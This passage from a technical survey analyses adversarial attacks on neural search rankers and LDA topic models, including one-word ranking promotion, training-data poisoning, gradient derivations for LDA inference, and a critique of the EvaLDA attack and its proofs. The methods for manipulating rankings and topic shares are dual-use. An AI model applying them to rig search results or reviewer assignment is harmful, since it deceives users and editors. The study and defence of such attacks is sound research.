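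With r = 1, this is the targeted margin again, with documents in place of classes.

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, tried to raise a passage in a search ranking by inserting or replacing a single word. They average the word vectors of the query and take the word whose vector is closest to that average, which they call the query centre. One version of the attack puts this word at the start of the passage, and another replaces the most similar word already there with it. Neither version needs access to the ranking model.

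A white-box version looks for the best position with the help of a gradient. Its loss compares the target passage with every rival d′ in the list:

L = Σ_d′ max(0, β − f(q, d) + f(q, d′))

A rival passage adds nothing to the loss once the target passage outscores it by at least the margin β. Suppose β is 0.5, the target passage scores 2.0 and three rivals score 2.6, 2.3 and 1.5. The rivals contribute 1.1, 0.8 and 0, so the loss is 1.9. An edit that raises the target's score to 2.4 lowers the loss to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and moves the target from third place to second.

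Karmakar and colleagues compute the gradient of this loss for each token and keep the 20 positions where it is largest. They then insert the query centre at each of these positions in turn, run the ranker and keep the version with the highest score. Because they choose the word beforehand, they use the gradient only to shorten the list of positions.

They tested the attack on two neural rankers, one based on BERT and the other, monoT5, on a different transformer. Each ranker reordered 100 passages that a simpler keyword method had retrieved. The comparison includes PRADA, an earlier attack that replaces several words and that, in this test, also had access to the ranker's gradients. These are the results for 43 queries from a 2019 search benchmark:

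| Attack | Success, BERT | Places gained | Tokens changed | Success, monoT5 | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 17.8 | 12.3% | 69.8% | 11.6 |
| Word at the start | 56.6% | 8.2 | 1.0% | 57.5% | 9.2 |
| Word in place of a similar one | 38.1% | 4.6 | 0.8% | 53.8% | 7.5 |
| Word at the best position | 91.0% | 13.0 | 1.5% | 65.2% | 11.8 |

One well-placed word does nearly as well as PRADA with far fewer changes. But "success" here means any rise in rank, even by one place, which is closer to an untargeted goal than a targeted one. In the example with three rivals, moving from third place to second counts as a success even if the attacker needed to beat the leader. Passages ranked roughly 40th to 80th were the easiest to promote, but one in 60th place that gains the average 13 places ends up 47th, where few people would see it. Karmakar and colleagues point out that such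 a move can still matter when a search system passes only the upper part of the list to another ranking stage.

They suggest that top passages have little room to improve and that bottom ones are too far from the query for one word to help. Another possible reason is that scores are closer together in the middle of the list, so a small gain moves a passage past several others. Success rates for a fixed goal, such as reaching the top ten, would help separate these explanations.

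An attacker may also want the same edit to raise a document's rank for a group of queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, give the example of a shoe seller who wants a page to rise for both "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". In their definition, an altered document succeeds at level α if its rank improves for at least a share α of the queries in the group and its similarity to the original stays above a set minimum. Here too, a rise of any size counts. In one of their two datasets, a group has 20 queries on average, so success at level 0.5 typically requires a rise for about ten of them.

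In both search attacks, the rivals' scores stay fixed because the ranker scores each document separately and the attacker edits only one. Editing a paper to get a particular reviewer is harder because the system compares the edited paper with every reviewer. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that words that raise one reviewer's score also raise the scores of others who work on the same topics.

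## Whether a topic model has a gradient: the 2015 poisoning attack on LDA

An author who wants a particular reviewer needs to know how each word of the paper shifts the whole topic mixture θ. The derivative of θ with respect to the word counts would show this. Both groups that attacked LDA wrote that gradient attacks do not work on it, but they worded the claim differently and gave several reasons.

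### The claim and its parts

Zhou and colleagues called gradient attacks infeasible because Gibbs sampling is far more complicated than a forward pass. They also named two other difficulties, that text is discrete and that a whole document allows a huge number of edits.

Eisenhofer and colleagues make claims of varying strength about gradients in topic models. In their introduction, they write that in LDA's topic space "neither gradients nor an explicit decision boundary exist". In their background section, they say only that gradients are not "directly available". They make their strongest claim in their review of earlier work, where they count word-importance attacks as gradient attacks and declare both inapplicable to probabilistic topic models in general. They also mention that finding the right edits is NP-hard and that LDA gives single words little weight.

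Most of these reasons apply to neural classifiers as well, and people attack those with gradients all the time.

| Reason | True of neural text classifiers? | Does it rule out a derivative? |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts are whole numbers | Yes, words are discrete for them too | No |
| The best set of edits is hard to find | Yes | No, it concerns the search |
| Inference is slow | Less so | No |
| A single word has little effect | Often, in long texts | No, the derivative is just small |
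| θ has no closed formula | No | No |
| Gibbs sampling gives random results | Usually not | Only for a single run |

The hardness result is about choosing among combinations of edits. Zhou and colleagues state it for an attacker who can learn the effect of any edit without any computation, so the difficulty can't come from LDA's inference. Their proof is also incomplete, because it relates the attack to a known hard problem without showing how to build a topic model that reproduces an arbitrary instance of that problem. In any case, HotFlip doesn't find the best combination of edits either, but uses the gradient to find a good one.

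A gradient is much more useful when inference is slow than when the target is a fast classifier. If each run of LDA takes seconds, an attacker doesn't have time to try ten thousand replacements one by one, but a derivative can score all of them after one run.

The small weight of each word helps a gradient attack in one respect, because a linear estimate is most accurate for small changes and replacing one word in a 5,000-word paper changes the input very little. HotFlip often makes much larger changes when it swaps one word's embedding for another's.

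The remaining problems are that θ has no formula and that Gibbs sampling is random. Autobid, the reviewer-assignment program, has only the first problem because it gets θ from gensim, an open-source Python library that implements variational inference.

### How Mei and Zhu differentiated LDA

Mei and Zhu attacked LDA by gradient descent in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2015), six years before the first of the two claims was published. In their poisoning attack, the attacker makes the smallest possible changes to the documents on which a user trains LDA so that the user sees topics the attacker chose.

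The attack is formulated as a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. In the inner problem, the user trains the model to find the topics φ that fit the corpus. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for a corpus that makes this training produce the desired φ. To improve a corpus step by step, the attacker needs the derivative of the trained topics with respect to the word counts.

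Mei and Zhu obtained it in five steps:

1. Let the word counts take any real value, so that a document may contain a word 3.2 times.
2. Replace the training procedure by the equations that hold once it has finished, its optimality conditions.
3. Differentiate those equations with the implicit function theorem.
4. Approximate the inverse of a very large matrix that appears in the result.
5. After the descent, round the counts back to whole numbers.

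The first step is harmless for variational inference because its update equations only multiply and add the counts, which works as well with 3.2 as with 3.

The third step removes the need for a formula. Suppose a program finds a positive number u with u² = n by trial and error. Its answer for n = 9 is u = 3. To find how u responds to n, one can ignore the program and differentiate both sides of the equation. This gives 2u · du/dn = 1, so the slope at n = 9 is 1/6. In general, if u stands for all the numbers the inner problem determines and F(u, n) = 0 for its optimality conditions, then

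∂F/∂u · du/dn + ∂F/∂n = 0

du/dn = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂n

The attacker runs the update loop once to find u and doesn't have to differentiate the loop. The method requires only that the matrix ∂F/∂u have an inverse at the solution.

A model with 50 topics and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 500,000 topic-word values. In training, that matrix has 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries for these values alone, so the attack needs an approximate inverse. The descent can also stop at a local optimum, so Mei and Zhu do not claim to find the smallest possible change to the corpus. They demonstrated such attacks in experiments and discussed possible defences.

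Gibbs sampling and variational inference approximate the same posterior for LDA, so a corpus poisoned with variational gradients should tend to distort the topics learned by either method. The two methods can still produce different topics, so the attack is not guaranteed to transfer.

Zhou and colleagues set this work apart from their own because it poisons the training data and uses variational inference. They also noted that a poisoning attacker must be able to edit the entire training corpus, which is harder in practice. Both differences are real, but neither explains why an evasion attacker could not use the same derivative. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked a system that uses variational inference but do not cite the 2015 paper.

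### From poisoning to evasion

Evasion is the easier case for this method. The extension below is derived from LDA's update equations and is not a result from Mei and Zhu's paper.

When a trained model processes a new document, φ is fixed and only the K topic totals γ_k remain to be found. Let r_vk be the share of word v that belongs to topic k, which is the same for every occurrence of the word. The update equations from variational inference, at the point where they stop changing, are

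γ_k = α + Σ_v n_v r_vk

r_vk = φ_kv exp(Ψ(γ_k)) / Σ_j φ_jv exp(Ψ(γ_j))

Adding a little of word v affects γ_k in two ways. The word contributes its own share r_vk. The new totals then change how every other word in the document divides among the topics, which changes the totals again. Write g_v for the list of the K derivatives ∂γ_k/∂n_v, and r_v for the list of the K shares. Differentiating the equations gives

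g_v = r_v + J g_v, so g_v = (I − J)⁻¹ r_v

J_kj = Ψ′(γ_j) Σ_w n_w r_wk (δ_kj − r_wj)

where I is the identity matrix, δ_kj is 1 when k = j and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the words w in the document. Since θ_k is γ_k divided by N + Kα,

∂θ_k/∂n_v = (g_vk − θ_k) / (N + Kα)

The matrix J has one row and one column per topic. With 120 topics it has 14,400 entries, which a laptop can handle in a fraction of a second. J does not depend on v, so the attacker solves the system once and then scores every word in the vocabulary, including words not yet in the document.

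The ten-word document about money and rivers shows how well the estimate works. It contains "money" and "loan" five times between them, "bank" four times and "river" once, with α = 0.5. The update loop settles at γ = (8.82, 2.18), so the money topic has a share of 0.80. The formula gives these slopes for that share:

| Word added | Slope of the money topic's share |
|---|---|
| money | +0.028 |
| bank | +0.003 |
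| river | −0.122 |

Replacing one "money" with "river" should therefore change the share by −0.122 − 0.028 = −0.150. Running the loop again on the edited document gives a share of 0.651, a change of −0.151.

Much of that change is indirect. If each "bank" had kept its old division between the topics, the share would have fallen by only 1/11, or 0.091. The rest comes from the four uses of "bank", which shift towards the river topic once a second "river" appears. The matrix J includes this effect, which a simple count of topic words would leave out.

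An attacker could use these slopes much as HotFlip does, rerunning the update loop after each replacement. Each step makes a whole replacement, so the result needs no rounding.

### The slope of the exact posterior

Gibbs sampling needs a different approach because a single run uses random draws to assign whole numbers of words to topics, so its result has no useful derivative. But an attacker cares about the average over many runs, which can change smoothly even when each draw changes abruptly.

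The draws approximate the posterior distribution of θ given the text. Leaving out constants, Sontag and Roy write it as the prior multiplied by the probability of each word. Grouping equal words together gives

p(θ | text) ∝ p(θ) × Π_v (Σ_j θ_j φ_jv)^(n_v)

The counts appear only as exponents, and an exponent can be any real number. Let f_v = log(Σ_j θ_j φ_jv), the log-probability of word v under the mixture θ. The posterior is then proportional to p(θ) × exp(Σ_v n_v f_v). The mean of θ_k is a ratio of two integrals over this expression, and differentiating it with respect to n_v multiplies the integrand by f_v in each. The quotient rule gives

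∂E[θ_k]/∂n_v = E[θ_k f_v] − E[θ_k] E[f_v] = Cov(θ_k, f_v)

This is a standard property of distributions with this exponential form, applied here to LDA. It means that adding v raises topic k if mixtures that contain more of k also make v more probable.

A case with two topics and a vocabulary of two words, a and b, can be worked out by hand. The first topic gives the words probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With a flat prior and no text, θ_1 averages 0.5. The covariance of θ_1 with log(0.2 + 0.6θ_1) is 0.109, so the predicted average after a first word a is 0.609. The true average is 0.6, so the estimate is close even though adding a word to an empty text is the largest possible step relative to the text's length.

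For a longer text, the attacker estimates the covariance from samples. After each retained pass of the Gibbs sampler, the attacker draws a θ from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters N_k + α, and records θ_k and the value of f_v for each word of interest. The covariance between the recorded values of θ_k and f_v is the estimated slope.

The attacker can use the same draws for every word in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, where a topic's share varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, ranking a thousand words by deleting each in turn took about 200,000 runs. If f_v varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, 400 independent draws estimate its covariance with that share to within a standard error of at most about 0.0007 for each of the thousand words. Successive passes of the sampler are correlated, so the attacker would need more than 400 passes, but they can all come from one chain.

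### Flat regions

Some users of LDA want the single most probable θ instead of an average. In the two-word model with a flat prior, this has a formula. The mixture gives word a the probability 0.2 + 0.6θ_1, and the likelihood is highest when this equals the observed share of a in the text. Hence

θ_1 = (n_a/N − 0.2) / 0.6

held between 0 and 1. In a text of 100 words with 50 of each kind, θ_1 is 0.5, and each replacement of b by a raises it by 1/60.

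If the text contains only 15 uses of a, the formula gives a negative number and θ_1 stays at 0. The first five replacements bring n_a to 20 but leave θ_1 at 0, and the sixth raises it to 1/60. The slope is exactly zero over the first five, so the gradient of θ_1 alone gives an attack no basis for choosing one word over another.

Confident neural classifiers also have nearly flat outputs, and Papernot and colleagues avoided the problem by differentiating the scores that go into the softmax. An attacker can do something similar here by following the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with θ_1 at θ_1 = 0, which is 3n_a − 0.75n_b. With 15 uses of a and 85 of b, the rate is −18.75, so the optimum stays at zero. Each replacement of b with a adds 3.75, and the topic appears as soon as the rate is positive. The posterior mean of θ_1 has no flat stretch in this model, because θ_1 and the log-probability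 of a always rise together and so have positive covariance.

### Where θ can jump

The prior is flat when α = 1. Sontag and Roy point out that it then has no effect on which θ is best, and that for any α of at least 1 the log posterior is a concave function of θ. The best θ is easy to find because the function has no separate peaks.

When α is below 1, the prior favors mixtures in which some topics have almost no share. Its density grows without limit as a share approaches zero, so Sontag and Roy set a minimum share ε to keep the problem meaningful. They then proved that in every best solution, each topic's share is either close to ε or above a certain higher value. As the text changes, a topic's share can therefore cross that gap only in one jump. Their formula for the upper edge of the gap contains the factor exp(−3/α), which makes it tiny for realistic values of α, so the theorem does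 not establish how large the jump is in practice.

In the two-word model, the jump can be nearly as large as possible. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the most probable θ_1 for an 11-word text with six uses of a and five of b is 0.999. Replacing one a with b moves it to 0.001. The slope is zero on each side of the jump, so the derivative doesn't indicate that a jump is near. With the flat prior, the same edit moves θ_1 only from 0.58 to 0.42.

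The median α in Sontag and Roy's 200-topic model was even smaller, at 0.01. But most programs do not return the most probable θ, and their approximations often change less abruptly. For the same 11 words and α of 0.1, variational inference gives 0.59 before the edit and 0.41 after.

With variational inference, the gradient can badly underestimate the effect of replacing a word when most words in the document fit two topics equally well. Suppose a document contains "bank" ten times and "money" once, again with α = 0.1. Inference assigns each "bank" to whichever topic has the larger share, which increases that share further, and repeated updates bring the money topic's share to 0.99. If "river" replaces "money", the share becomes 0.01. The gradient at the original document predicts a change of only −0.09, about a tenth of the actual change. For fractional word counts between these two documents,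 the share changes very steeply in the middle and hardly at all near the ends.

The exact posterior gives a different result for this document. "Bank" has the same probability under both topics, so it gives no information about the mixture, and the mean share of the money topic falls from 0.92 to 0.08. The covariance formula predicts a change of −0.83, which is exactly right. The poor prediction in the variational case therefore comes from the approximation, and an attacker who wants to fool a program has to account for the approximation it uses.

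Sampling can also fail. According to Sontag and Roy, a sampler can draw approximate samples from the posterior in polynomial time when α is at least 1, though the known guarantee for one such method contains a constant of 10³⁰. They proved that approximate sampling is NP-hard for extremely small α, and they did not settle the range in between. The covariance still exists in the hard cases, but a sampler may stay near one kind of mixture for so long that its draws give a wrong estimate.

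These are limits on how far an attacker can trust a gradient. HotFlip has similar limits, which attackers handle by running the model on a shortlist of the best candidates. In the "bank" example, the gradient gives the wrong size for the change but the right direction, so "river" would very probably be on the shortlist.

### Topic models trained by backpropagation

Besides using the implicit function theorem, one can differentiate a loop by unfolding it into a chain, as Papernot and colleagues did with recurrent networks. *End-to-end Learning of LDA by Mirror-Descent Back Propagation over a Deep Architecture* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to LDA in the same year as the poisoning attack. Chen and colleagues needed the derivative of the prediction error with respect to φ to learn topics that would help predict a label, such as the star rating of a review, not to attack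 the model.

They look for the most probable θ by mirror descent, an optimisation method that suits quantities which must stay positive and add up to one. It starts with equal shares and repeats the update

θ_k ← θ_k × exp(η [Σ_v n_v φ_kv / (Σ_j θ_j φ_jv) + (α − 1)/θ_k]) / C

where η is the step size and C rescales the shares so that they add up to one. The first term in the brackets raises topics that explain the words of the document. The second is the effect of the prior, and when α is below 1 it pushes small topics towards zero.

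In the two-word model with 60 uses of a, 40 of b and a flat prior, the sums for the two topics start at 112 and 88. With a step size of 0.01, the first update multiplies the ratio of the topics' shares by exp(0.24), which raises θ_1 from 0.50 to 0.56. Further updates move it towards the optimum of 0.67.

Chen and colleagues run a small, fixed number of these rounds and treat each as a layer of a neural network. An output layer then turns θ into a prediction. Each round uses only multiplications, divisions and exponentials, so ordinary backpropagation works through all of them. The word counts n_v enter every round, so the backward pass that computes the derivative with respect to φ can also compute the derivative with respect to n_v, which an evasion attacker needs.

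The method is practical on real text. The computation per round is proportional to the number of distinct words in the document times the number of topics. Chen and colleagues used data that included 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, and report predictions better than those of earlier supervised topic models and on a par with those of deep neural networks. They trained these models for prediction, so their φ differs from what ordinary LDA training would produce, but inferring θ from a document works the same way for any φ.

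Later neural topic models don't use the loop. In ProdLDA, which Srivastava and Sutton introduced in 2017, a neural network called an encoder estimates the topic mixture from the word counts in one forward pass. Someone who has such a model can compute its gradient the same way as for a text classifier, so the statement about probabilistic topic models in general is too broad.

### What "not applicable" can fairly mean

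The claim that gradients "do not exist" is correct for one run of a Gibbs sampler, because the output is a random set of whole numbers. Existing attack programs also do not run on LDA without changes, because a library such as gensim returns θ without a derivative and HotFlip expects a network that can supply one. For this second case, "not directly available" is a more accurate description than "do not exist".

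Zhou and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows φ, and so do Eisenhofer and colleagues in their first set of experiments. In their second set, the attacker trains surrogate models and so knows φ for each of those. Lack of access to the model therefore did not prevent a gradient attack, and the steps after θ would not prevent one either. Autobid scores a reviewer by multiplying the reviewer's share of each topic by the paper's share and adding up the products, so the slope of the score is the same weighted sum of the slopes of θ. The final ranking changes in jumps, but a gradient attack can use the scores behind the ranking, just as it uses the scores behind a classifier's label.

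Word-importance attacks need no derivative from the model, and the objection to them is how much computation they take. Against variational inference, ranking the words of a paper takes one run of the inference loop for each distinct word, perhaps one or two thousand runs. Against Gibbs sampling, the computation may well be prohibitive. Zhou and colleagues avoided it by replacing the sampler with a differentiable formula for θ in terms of the word counts.

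Neither group tested an attack that used the derivative of θ, so it remains unknown whether a gradient attack would beat their methods. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with four simple rules for choosing words, some of them random. Eisenhofer and colleagues compared theirs with a basic hill-climbing search and with copying words from papers that already had the desired reviewer. The two groups' results show that an attacker can do without gradients, but not how many edits or how much computing time a gradient would have saved.

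## EvaLDA: moving one topic by replacing words

Zhou and colleagues present EvaLDA as the first evasion attack on LDA. It raises or lowers the share of one topic in a document by replacing a few words. The attacker knows φ, the word distribution of each topic, and estimates the effect of each replacement with a short formula instead of running the Gibbs sampler.

### The goal and the limits on edits

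The attacker first picks a topic k. To promote it, the attacker maximises the gain in its share,

Q = θ_k(altered text) − θ_k(original text)

and to demote it, the attacker maximises the same difference with its sign reversed. The topic is chosen in advance, so the attack is targeted. It has no threshold for success, however, and a gain of any size counts for something.

EvaLDA caps the share of words replaced and also requires the vectors of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 (a cosine distance of at most 0.6). TextFooler required a similarity of at least 0.7. Attackers can also take replacements from WordNet's lists of synonyms.

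### The surrogate formula

Zhou and colleagues replace the Gibbs sampler with a surrogate that draws a topic for every word at once, instead of one word at a time, using the topic counts from the previous round. They then work with the expected counts instead of the random ones. If topic k had N_k words in the previous round, a word v that occurs n_v times adds n_v φ_kv N_k / N to the topic's new count. Adding this up over all words and dividing by N gives

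θ_k(new) = θ_k(old) × s_k, where s_k = Σ_v n_v φ_kv / N

The number s_k is the average probability of the document's words under topic k. If every topic starts with a share of 1/K, then after t rounds

θ_k = (1/K) × (s_k)^t

The derivation assumes that α is close to zero, although the experiments use 0.1.

EvaLDA then chooses the edits in four steps:

1. It sets aside stop words and other unimportant words.
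2. For each remaining word, it collects the permitted replacements.
3. It uses the formula to compute the gain Q from each replacement on its own, and keeps the best one for each word.
4. It sorts the words by this gain and replaces them from the top until it reaches the limit.

### Why the number of rounds makes no difference

The formula has a consequence that Zhou and colleagues do not mention. Replacing one occurrence of word w with w′ changes s_k by (φ_kw′ − φ_kw)/N, so the gain is

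Q = (1/K) × [(s_k + (φ_kw′ − φ_kw)/N)^t − (s_k)^t]

For any positive t, the estimated gain increases with φ_kw′ − φ_kw. The value of t therefore affects the size of the gains but not their order, and EvaLDA uses only the order.

In a 100-word document with s_k = 0.010, replacing a word with one whose probability under the topic is 0.050 higher raises s_k to 0.0105. If the new word's probability is 0.020 higher, s_k rises to 0.0102.

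| Rounds t | Estimated rise in θ_k, first swap | Estimated rise in θ_k, second swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 21.6% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 12.6% |

The first swap ranks highest in every row. Zhou and colleagues tried values of t from 1 to 6, found that the results hardly varied, and took this as a sign of robustness. They used t = 4 afterward because it gave the largest change in rank. Apart from ties, the formula should select the same edits for all six values, so the differences in results probably come from randomness elsewhere in the experiment.

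The same algebra connects EvaLDA to gradient attacks. With N held fixed, the surrogate's derivative with respect to n_v is φ_kv times a factor that is the same for every word. HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap by subtracting the old word's derivative from the new word's, so it ranks the swaps exactly as EvaLDA does. EvaLDA amounts to a single gradient step on a simplified copy of LDA, though its designers call gradient attacks on LDA infeasible.

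Sorting is also optimal against this surrogate. The changes to s_k from separate swaps add up, and θ_k always rises with s_k, so the swaps with the largest individual gains form the best set. Any weakness in EvaLDA's choice of edits therefore comes from the difference between the surrogate and LDA.

### The missing normalisation

One such difference arises because the derivation does not scale the values from the Gibbs rule to add up to one across the topics, so the surrogate uses them unscaled.

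In the earlier ten-word document about money and rivers, the formula gives s = 0.30 for the money topic and 0.17 for the river topic. After four rounds, the estimated shares are 0.004 and 0.0004, which add up to far less than one. With the scaling restored, the money topic's share is 0.70 after one round and 0.78 after two, then approaches 0.83 with more rounds.

Scaling also affects the order of the swaps. If it didn't, the wrong totals would not matter. "Money" and "bank" both have probability 1/3 under the money topic, so EvaLDA estimates no gain from replacing "bank" with "money". But "bank" is just as probable under the river topic, where "money" never occurs. In variational inference with α = 0.5 as before, the swap raises the money topic's share from 0.80 to 0.82.

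In general, the formula overrates words that are common in the chosen topic but equally common in others. Removing stop words helps only partly, because a collection of machine-learning papers also has its own common words, such as "model" and "data". A better estimate would need little extra computation. One properly scaled round, starting from equal shares, gives

θ_k = (1/N) × Σ_v n_v × φ_kv / Σ_j φ_jv

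which values a word by how much more typical it is of topic k than of the other topics. By this measure, "money" counts 1 for the money topic, "bank" counts 1/2 and "river" counts 0.

### Experiments on conference papers and news

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the edits on LDA itself, so the tests do not depend on the surrogate's accuracy. They trained one model with 120 topics on 6,562 papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and another with 75 topics on 1,571 news stories from the Associated Press (AP). For each setting, they attacked 50 randomly chosen test documents. The test papers averaged 3,211 words, and the test stories averaged 192.

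In the standard NIPS setting, the attacker may replace 1 per cent of the words, about 32 in an average paper, to promote the topic with the tenth-largest share. The limit for AP is 2 per cent, or three words in an average story, and the chosen topic starts in sixth place. These are the average changes by source of replacements:

| Replacements from | Places moved, NIPS | Change in share, NIPS | Places moved, AP | Change in share, AP |
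|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 2.60 | 0.017 | 0.89 | 0.023 |
| WordNet synonyms | 0.54 | 0.003 | 0.43 | 0.012 |
| Both | 2.60 | 0.017 | 0.93 | 0.023 |

The paper's main result, a rise from tenth to about seventh place on NIPS, comes from the last row. If every replaced word had moved to the chosen topic from another, the topic's share would have risen by only 0.01. The actual change was 0.017, which suggests that some unedited words also changed topic, as "bank" did in the earlier example.

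The result depends on loose replacements. With WordNet synonyms, the topic moved only about half a place on either dataset. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's success rate fell sharply when they allowed only close synonyms. Zhou and colleagues checked the altered texts with automatic measures rather than human readers. One measure, the distance between BERT's vectors for the words around each edit before and after the change, averaged about 0.02.

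Topics that started lower in the ranking gained more places, although their shares grew by about as much as those of other topics. The attack also worked for demoting topics. The highest-ranked topics lost the most share but fell no more places than the others, because they had started further ahead.

### Weak baselines and an absolute value

No earlier evasion attack on LDA existed for comparison, so Zhou and colleagues devised four simple baselines:

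| Baseline | Words to replace | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | random | random |
| B2 | random | nearest word vector |
| B3 | those most related to the chosen topic | random |
| B4 | those most related to the chosen topic | nearest word vector |

EvaLDA moved the chosen topic further than all four in nearly every setting. But B3 and B4, as described, replace the words that support the chosen topic. That makes sense for demotion, but in a promotion test it should usually push the topic down.

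The measure of success obscures this problem because Zhou and colleagues use absolute values for the changes in both rank (|Rank′ − Rank|) and share. A topic that falls three places therefore scores the same as one that rises three. B3 did well in some of the AP promotion tests. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its random replacements being more likely to shift the topic, but they do not say in which direction. If B3 mostly lowered the topic, its score in a promotion test should have been negative.

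An absolute value also turns the sampler's random variation into apparent success. Signed differences cancel out over 50 documents, whereas absolute ones add up.

The WordNet results give a rough upper limit for random variation, because they include it along with whatever the edits achieved. Variation alone should therefore produce an average change in share of no more than about 0.003 on NIPS and 0.012 on AP. The NIPS result of 0.017 is well above its limit, so most of it probably comes from the edits. The AP result of 0.023 is only about twice its limit, so chance may account for a fair part of it. EvaLDA's lead over B1 is further evidence of a real effect, because random variation would raise both scores.

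### Two words in a news story

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the attack with a 111-word AP story about a murder trial. EvaLDA replaced "testimony" with "conviction" and "judge" with "prosecutor". The chosen topic rose from tenth place to fourth, and its share from 0.0204 to 0.1327.

Both edits introduce factual errors. One changes an expert witness's testimony on Thursday afternoon to the witness's conviction, and the other changes a judge who had broken his wrists in a road accident to a prosecutor. A reader would still recognise a story about a trial, so the topics should stay much the same, but anyone following the case would notice the mistakes.

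The jump in share is also surprisingly large, given that two words make up less than 2 per cent of the text. The published shares match 2/98 (0.0204) and 13/98 (0.1327), so the model's vocabulary may have included 98 of the story's 111 words, with the topic growing from two words to thirteen. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, the two new words account for at most two of the eleven gained, and at least nine words already in the story changed topic.

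The attack could have made "trial" and "charges" switch topics. Both words may fit more than one topic about courts and crime, and the Gibbs rule favours whichever topic already has more words in the document, so adding "conviction" and "prosecutor" could have moved them to the same topic. But the same rule also makes groups of words switch topics together by chance, which could explain the switch instead.

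Suppose that the edits had no effect, that the topic had 7.5 of the 98 words on average, and that each word received its topic independently. The count would then have a standard deviation of 2.6 words in one run, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 3.7. The gain of eleven words is about three times that, so independent noise is an unlikely explanation for a document picked at random. But the words do not receive their topics independently, and a group that switches together can change the count by much more. Zhou and colleagues also do not explain how they chose this story and topic. The gain of six places is far above the AP average of less than one, although that average is for topics starting in sixth place, which have less room to rise.

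There may also have been no sampling noise. Zhou and colleagues used the Python package lda, which trains its models by Gibbs sampling. For new documents, however, its documentation describes an "iterated-pseudocount estimation" that repeats an update until the result stops changing, for at most 20 rounds by default. Such a routine normally uses fractional counts and gives the same answer each time. Zhou and colleagues report 500 iterations for each test document but don't name the routine. Their description and the whole-number counts suggest random draws but don't prove that there were any.

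One could measure how much of the jump the edits caused by running the sampler a few hundred times on each version of the story and comparing the average shares. Zhou and colleagues do not report doing this.

### The hardness proof

To prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, Zhou and colleagues start from a general problem known to be hard: choosing at most C items to minimize any given function f of the chosen set. They match items to words, C to the limit on replacements, and f to the best gain an attacker can get by replacing a given set of words.

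The proof equates the two functions. It does not construct, for any given f, a table φ, a document and lists of permitted replacements that make the change in θ_k reproduce f. It therefore shows only that the attack is a special case of a general problem, and a special case of a hard problem can be easy. For example, the attack on EvaLDA's own surrogate can be solved by sorting.

The proof has a second gap. It assumes the best gain for a given set of words is quick to compute, because one pass through the vocabulary finds the best replacement for each word. That works only if the best replacement for one word does not depend on the replacements for the others, which Zhou and colleagues do not show for LDA. Their proof does not establish that the problem is hard, though it may well be.

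### Hard problems with easy gradients

Even a valid proof would not rule out gradient attacks. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, showed that choosing the best word replacements can be NP-hard for classifiers too, including very simple ones. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. Each word contributes its number to a total if it stays and nothing if the attacker replaces it. The score is highest when the total hits the target. (As printed, the proof maximises the squared distance to the target where it needs to minimise it, but correcting the sign repairs the argument.)

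Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target is 12. The score is −(total − 12)², which has a derivative everywhere. The total starts at 25, and following the gradient removes the 9 first, which leaves 16. Removing the 5 next brings the total to 11. No single further change improves on that, so the search stops one short of the target even though the gradient was available at every step. Removing the 5 and the 8 instead would have left exactly 12.

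Lei and colleagues also proved that the problem becomes easy if the attacker replaces the classifier's score with its linear estimate. Each word then has a fixed gain, and the attacker picks the words with the largest gains. This holds for both word counts and word vectors, and EvaLDA's surrogate creates the same situation. For some simplified neural networks, they showed that an edit adds less when it is made later, so a greedy search is guaranteed at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain.

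The experiments compare three ways of choosing replacements in attacks on a convolutional network, with at most 20 per cent of the words changed. The first relies on the linear estimate alone. The second measures the effect of every replacement and makes the best one. The third uses the size of the gradient to pick five words, then measures the effect of replacing them in combination.

| Method | Success, fake news | Success, spam | Success, Yelp |
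|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Measured effect, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient, then measured effect of five words | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The third method also took only a fifth to a third of the time of the second. Lei and colleagues think noise explains part of its advantage. They left dropout on in the classifier, which disables random units, so the score varied slightly from run to run. The effect of one replacement was often too small to distinguish from this variation, but the effect of five was easier to see. An attacker who measures topic shares with a Gibbs sampler has the same problem and could also test edits in groups.

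These results suggest a way to improve EvaLDA. It relies on a linear ranking alone, like the weakest method in the table, and runs LDA only after making all its edits. An attacker could use the formula, or the implicit gradient of θ, to shortlist the most promising versions of the document and then run LDA on those.

### Later work on topic models

Zhou and colleagues left open whether the attack works on variational inference, whether it works without access to the model, and how to defend against it. They suggested that texts altered to mislead a Gibbs sampler might also mislead variational inference. EvaLDA's formula uses only φ and the word counts, so it would choose the same edits for either method if φ were the same. They did not test whether those edits would be equally effective against both.

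Few researchers seem to have taken up these questions. The attack on reviewer assignment by Eisenhofer and colleagues in 2023 addresses the first two, and it appears to be the only other substantial evasion attack on a topic model published by 2026. There seem to be no tested defences against such attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling* (2024) also attacks LDA, but its attacker has φ and tries to find out whether a particular document was in the training data. The attacker estimates the document's θ, computes statistics such as how evenly it spreads over the topics, and compares them with results from models trained on random halves of similar data.

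## Adversarial papers: choosing reviewers through a topic model

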